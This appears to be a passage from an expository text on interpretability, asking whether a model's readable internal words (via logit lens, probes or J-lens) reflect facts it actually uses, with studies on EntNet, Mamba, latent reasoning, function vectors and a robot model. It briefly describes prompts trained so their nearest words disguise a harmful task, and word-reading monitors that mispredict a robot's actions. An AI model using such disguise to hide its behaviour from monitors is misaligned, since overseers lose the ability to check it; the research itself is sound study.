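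A probe can also read a fact that a model stores in a direction far from any word's vector, because training finds the direction and the labels define what each output means. Researchers can then erase that direction, as Tang and colleagues did with the "remove" tag.

All of this requires labels, which a program can generate for bAbI or the boxes. For ordinary text, somebody has to decide in advance which facts to look for and label them in many examples. A nearest-word list can include a word that nobody thought to look for, such as "hallway" in the bedroom's slot.

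## Does a named word mean the model uses it, and does a missing word mean the fact is missing?

A nearest-word list can mislead by naming a fact that the network has stored but doesn't use, or by leaving out a fact that the network relies on. Both could have happened in the milk story. The network may have taken its answer from Mary's slot, in which case "garden" in the milk's slot was correct but had no effect on the answer. The milk's slot also needed some link to Mary so that its location would change when she went into the garden, and the list might not have shown that link.

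To answer either question, even with more accurate words, researchers have to change the stored vector and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the word.

### Readable facts that a model ignores

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open language model, descriptions of eight characters in a row and trained probes on its vectors at the ends of sentences. In the text about one character, the probes could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model stored the two traits in nearly unrelated directions (the probes' weights correlated at 0.11).

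To see whether the model used this information, they switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They took a list in which Alice is funny, replaced some of its vectors with those from a list in which she is tall, and asked the model whether anyone was tall. Replacing the vectors of Alice's sentence pushed the model towards "yes", but replacing those of Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although the probes had shown that such vectors also contain the previous character's trait. The result was the same when they asked for the name of the tall character.

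Changing what the next character's vectors contained about the previous character did change the answer to "Who came after Alice?" The model therefore uses this information for questions about order, but not for questions about one character's traits. An intervention that has no effect shows only that the model doesn't use the fact for that question.

Even when an edit changes the output, the model may not be using the new fact. Wang and Reid read the recurrent states of Mamba models as words, and also edited those states together with the residual stream. In one kind of test, the model had to work out a country and then give its language. Exchanging "Brazil" for "Mexico" in the model's vectors should have changed the answer to "Spanish". Across three Mamba models, such exchanges produced the intended answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials. However, the models were already weak at the task, answering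 the original question correctly in only 20 to 27 of the 90.

When the task was to name something in a category, a stronger edit put the target word among Mamba-2's top five next tokens in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the exchange. But in questions with two steps, the models often produced the inserted word itself. For example, if a model is asked for a scientist's first name after an edit from Einstein to Newton, "Isaac" would show that it used the new fact, while "Newton" would show only that the edit made the inserted word more likely.

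### Vectors trained to have misleading words

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to test how far a vector's nearest words can be from what the vector does. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors that is supplied with each input. These vectors act as an instruction, but training can set them to any values, and their nearest words usually look irrelevant to the task.

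Khashabi and colleagues trained them to have nearest words of the researchers' choosing. If $P$ is the sequence of $L$ learned vectors and $E$ contains the embeddings of a target text of the same length, they minimised

$$\text{task loss}(P) + 0.01\,\frac{\lVert P - E \rVert^2}{L}.$$

The first term rewards right answers, and the second keeps the vectors close to the target text. Training also started from the target text's embeddings. The 62 target texts were random sentences and instructions for unrelated tasks. The table compares the results for prompts trained with and without the second term.

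| Task | Accuracy without a target | Accuracy with a target | Word overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One set of vectors sorted news articles by topic, but its nearest words matched, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Vectors trained to read as a correct description of their task did no better than vectors trained to read as irrelevant text. Words that differed from the intended text were sometimes more informative than words that matched it. In a prompt for rating films, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is obviously connected with film reviews.

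This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, and a deep network can respond to small differences between them. Khashabi and colleagues found that making a prompt's nearest words match a chosen text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. They warn that someone could disguise a harmful prompt this way, for example one that ranks job applicants unfairly but reads as a harmless instruction.

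The result shows that misleading words can exist, but not that they are common in memories nobody designed to mislead. The training objective for these vectors included their nearest words, whereas EntNet's has no term for the words nearest a slot. EntNet also gives a slot less opportunity to affect the answer in ways its nearest words don't show. GPT-2 processes the prompt through dozens of layers, but an EntNet slot reaches the answer through the same matrices $H$ and $R$ that the readout uses. If $\phi$ is the identity, all the attention is on one slot and the question favours no room, the answer must be the room with the highest dot product in the readout. A slot's nearest words could still mislead if the slot gets no attention or contains something that matters only for later updates.

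### Readable steps in silent reasoning

Latent reasoning models are a less artificial case. They solve a problem in several steps by feeding their final internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing each step down. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models and given six such steps.

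On arithmetic problems, they compared each step's vector with the unembedding matrix and kept the top ten tokens. One problem was to find how long somebody spent on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The lists for it contained the two products, 30 and 40, and their sum, 70. For correctly answered problems, the lists contained a complete expected solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, when the search could take operands from the question. When it could not, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five tries per problem.

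They also changed numbers in the question to see whether the intermediate results changed accordingly. In 84% of the best model's correct answers, a full chain of steps passed at least two of three such checks for each step. This shows that the words change with the problem, which nobody has shown for "garden" in the milk's slot. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that this doesn't show that the model uses the words.

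On two sets of logic problems, the models hardly needed the silent reasoning steps. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short, even before the first step, the answers almost always stayed the same. Earlier work had described the steps as a parallel search through possible solutions. To find out where the good scores came from, the researchers trained models that could answer either immediately or after silent reasoning. On the logic problems, the two ways of answering differed in accuracy by no more than 0.4 percentage points, so the benefit probably came from training on worked solutions. The researchers therefore didn't look for readable steps in these problems.

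Cutting the reasoning short did change the arithmetic answers. But in the models that could answer either immediately or after silent steps, immediate answers were at most 5.9 points less accurate, and in two of the four models they were slightly more accurate. Training can make a model depend on its silent steps even when answering immediately would work about as well.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested the same two designs by replacing a single step's vector with zeros and letting the model continue. This changed 10% to 20% or more of the arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly under 10% of the commonsense answers. These changes show that something in the vector matters or that an empty vector disrupts the model, but they don't show whether the model uses the named word. A more direct test would change "30" to "20" in the crossword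 problem and check whether the answer becomes 60.

### Vectors that work without readable words

The opposite error is to treat a vector as empty because its nearest words make no sense. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which can make a language model do a task such as naming a country's capital. A researcher makes one by averaging the model's internal vectors after prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average after prompts without them. Adding this difference to the model's vector at the end of a new prompt, in a suitable layer, can replace the examples.

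Some function vectors, such as those for giving a past tense or a Spanish translation, produced right answers more than 90% of the time. Yet the 50 tokens nearest to them were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of those tokens were right answers to any item in the task. The vectors seem to encode the task rather than a particular answer, so we shouldn't expect answers such as "Paris" or "Rome" among their neighbours. Someone who judged these vectors by their nearest words would have wrongly dismissed them as noise.

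Nadaf's main comparison covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf checks whether a function vector gives the right answer more than 10% of the time, and whether that answer is among the logit lens's top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at the lens's best layer.

| | Vector produces the answer | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

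For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the function vector reached 88%, while the lens reached at most 5.6%.

These ten cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The lens read ordinary runs, without the function vector, so it may have missed the answer because the model wasn't going to give it. When Nadaf applied the lens to runs with the vector added, its score rose from 1.2% to 91.8% for the colours of objects in one Mistral model, but did not exceed 7.8% at any layer for capitals in Llama.

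The Llama result is odd because, after the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output. If the next token were usually the right capital, the lens should have shown it. A likely explanation is that an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens shows only the next one. Part of the gap may therefore come from answers that start with some other token.

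Nadaf also trained small neural networks as probes on the ordinary runs, with control probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In one Gemma model, the probe found a word's first letter 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the lens, so the information was there in a form the lens couldn't read.

Three of the five remaining cases concern object colours. The probes scored well on these, but so did the controls, because a list of ten guesses covers most of the common colours. Nadaf counts these cases as undecodable, but the test could hardly have detected the colours even if the vectors contained them.

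### A robot whose plan and movement disagree

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, found both kinds of error in one model, G0.5, which controls a two-armed robot. G0.5 receives camera images and an instruction, then writes a short plan such as "reach for the door handle with the right gripper". It then produces a token that selects an arm, followed by tokens that encode the movement. Six of its 24 blocks use attention, and the other 18 are Gated DeltaNet blocks, which carry a recurrent memory from token to token.

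The researchers used recorded scenes and decoded the movements without running them on a robot. In 35 scenes, one arm made a clear reaching movement, always the arm named in the instruction. They then tried to redirect the reach to the other arm.

The first method exchanged "left" and "right" in the vectors that the J-lens reads. This changed the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one, but redirected none of the 35 reaches. It stopped 11 of the reaches, while random edits of the same size stopped 0 to 5. A monitor that read the edited words would have predicted that the wrong arm would move.

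Changing the instruction itself redirected only 10 of the 35 reaches, so even a perfect edit might not have redirected many. Still, the actual edit redirected none, which is clearly fewer than 10.

The other tests forced both the plan's words and the arm tokens to name the other side, then replaced part of the model's memory of the prompt with memory from a different prompt.

| What they changed, in addition to the forced words and arm tokens | Reaches redirected, out of 35 |
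|---|---|
| nothing else | 3 |
| attention memory, from a prompt naming the other hand | 6 |
| recurrent memory, from a prompt naming the "free" hand | 10 |
| recurrent memory, from a prompt naming the "bare" hand | 12 |
| recurrent memory, from a prompt naming the other hand | 21 |

The recurrent memory clearly affects the movement, but a memory that names neither side accounts for about half of the redirected reaches, perhaps because it no longer holds the original instruction. The difference between 10 or 12 and 21 is better evidence that the memory contains the side to use.

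Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tried to read that side from the memory with the state lens that Wang and Reid had developed for Mamba. It ranked the side named in the prompt above the other side in 60 to 85 of 150 cases, depending on the block and the lens version, where chance would give 75. It also failed to identify the token the model had just read. Because the lens failed these basic checks, the missing word doesn't show that the fact is missing from the memory, and Palnitkar and Kurdydyk leave open whether the memory is readable.

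They also traced how the instruction reaches each kind of output. One attention block carried 44% of its effect on the plan's side word but none of its effect on the movement tokens, all of which came through the recurrent blocks. In the residual stream, the directions for "left" and "right" accounted for only 1% to 5% of the change caused by a different instruction. Adding a vector along these directions changed which arms moved in 1 of 36 scenes, while adding one along the rest of the change did so in 35.

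In at least one model of this kind, the words that the J-lens reads do affect what the model does next. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with the same architecture and no robot training, a text task in which it plans to move a marker left or right and then writes a minus or plus sign. Exchanging "left" and "right" with the J-lens changed the plan in all 100 prompts and the sign in 95. None of 24 random edits changed either.

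The same kind of readout, in two models with the same architecture, identified directions that controlled the outcome in one model and had almost no control over it in the other. Researchers therefore have to test separately, for each model and task, whether the model uses the directions a readout identifies. The comparison can't show that robot training caused the difference, because the two models did different tasks. G0.5 couldn't do the text task at all, and the 100 prompts were only a pilot.

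### Testing whether EntNet uses its slots

Swapping the contents of two people's slots after the story, the obvious test for EntNet, can't change any answer because the answer formula uses neither the keys nor the order of the slots.

Exchanging the contents of two slots during the story can have an effect, because the keys influence which slots the next sentence updates. For example, a network trained on task 1, which asks where people are, reads that Mary went to the kitchen and John went to the garden. The researcher exchanges the contents of their slots, and the network then reads "Mary went to the hallway". If the keys control the updates, the new location goes to the slot with Mary's key, which now holds John's content, so the network should place John in the hallway and leave Mary in the kitchen. If the contents control the updates, the exchange should not change either answer. The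 gate depends on both, so the result may lie in between. This would test whether "Mary's slot" still describes a slot correctly once the story has begun.

Shifting one slot from "kitchen" towards "garden" tests the location more directly, but the direction of the shift matters. If $\phi$ is the identity, the difference between the two rooms' scores is

$$(r_{\text{garden}} - r_{\text{kitchen}})\cdot q + \sum_j p_j\,(r_{\text{garden}} - r_{\text{kitchen}})\cdot H h_j .$$

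Each slot's contribution is one term of the sum, so a researcher with the trained network could calculate which slot produced an answer without changing anything. By the same formula, moving a slot along $H^\top(r_{\text{garden}} - r_{\text{kitchen}})$ must raise the score of "garden" relative to "kitchen" as long as the slot gets some attention and the attention weights stay the same, so a test that did this under those conditions would be guaranteed to succeed.

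A researcher can compute a fairer shift from real stories by averaging a slot's content over many stories in which its entity is in the garden, then subtracting the average for stories in which the entity is in the kitchen. The researcher adds this difference to the slot and rescales the slot to length 1. A shift computed this way also has a realistic size. Two tests on task 2 would be informative.

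| Story and edit | Answer to "Where is the milk?" | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen and picks up the milk there. Shift Mary's slot to "garden". | garden | The answer depends on Mary's slot. |
| | kitchen | Another slot, probably the milk's, is enough to produce the answer. |
| Mary carries the milk in the kitchen. Shift the milk's slot to "garden", then let Mary go to the hallway. | hallway | The network replaces the edited location as it would a real one. |
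| | garden | The edit favours a word but doesn't behave like a location. |

The first test would show how EntNet finds an object when its holder entered the room before picking it up, which the equations don't determine. The second test needs an extra check because, if the network takes its answer from Mary's slot, it will answer "hallway" whatever the milk's slot contains. The researcher should therefore also ask the question before Mary moves, when the answer should be "garden".

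A failed shift wouldn't prove the slot lacks the location. The network might store the location in both Mary's slot and the milk's, so that either is enough on its own. Shifting both would test this. The averages might also miss the direction the network uses.

A successful shift needs controls too, because a change in the output doesn't by itself show that the network uses a particular fact. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests memory in robot systems, reports that interventions on memory changed individual outcomes but didn't establish that the systems used the fact relevant to the task. In EntNet, a shift towards "bedroom" should produce "bedroom", and a random shift of the same size should produce no particular room. Questions about the football are another control. The edit doesn't change the football's slot, so the answer can change only if the network also uses the edited slot.

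There seems to be no published test of this kind on EntNet, but one has given a positive result in another network. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. Training scored only the final answer, but the intermediate entities were readable with the logit lens. The researchers replaced the vector at an early position with one from a chain that had the same relations but a different starting entity. In 73.4% of 64 chains, the network applied the remaining relations to the new entity and gave the answer that followed. This is the kind of use that "Isaac" would have shown for Newton.

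In a second design, Liang and colleagues also found that a network can keep a fact in a form it no longer uses. A relation's vector changed after the network applied it. When they put the changed vector back at the moment the network needed the relation, the network took the right step only 9.4% of the time. Adding one fixed direction, the same for different relations, raised this to 93.8%, so the relation was still in the vector, but the network needed a separate signal to use it.
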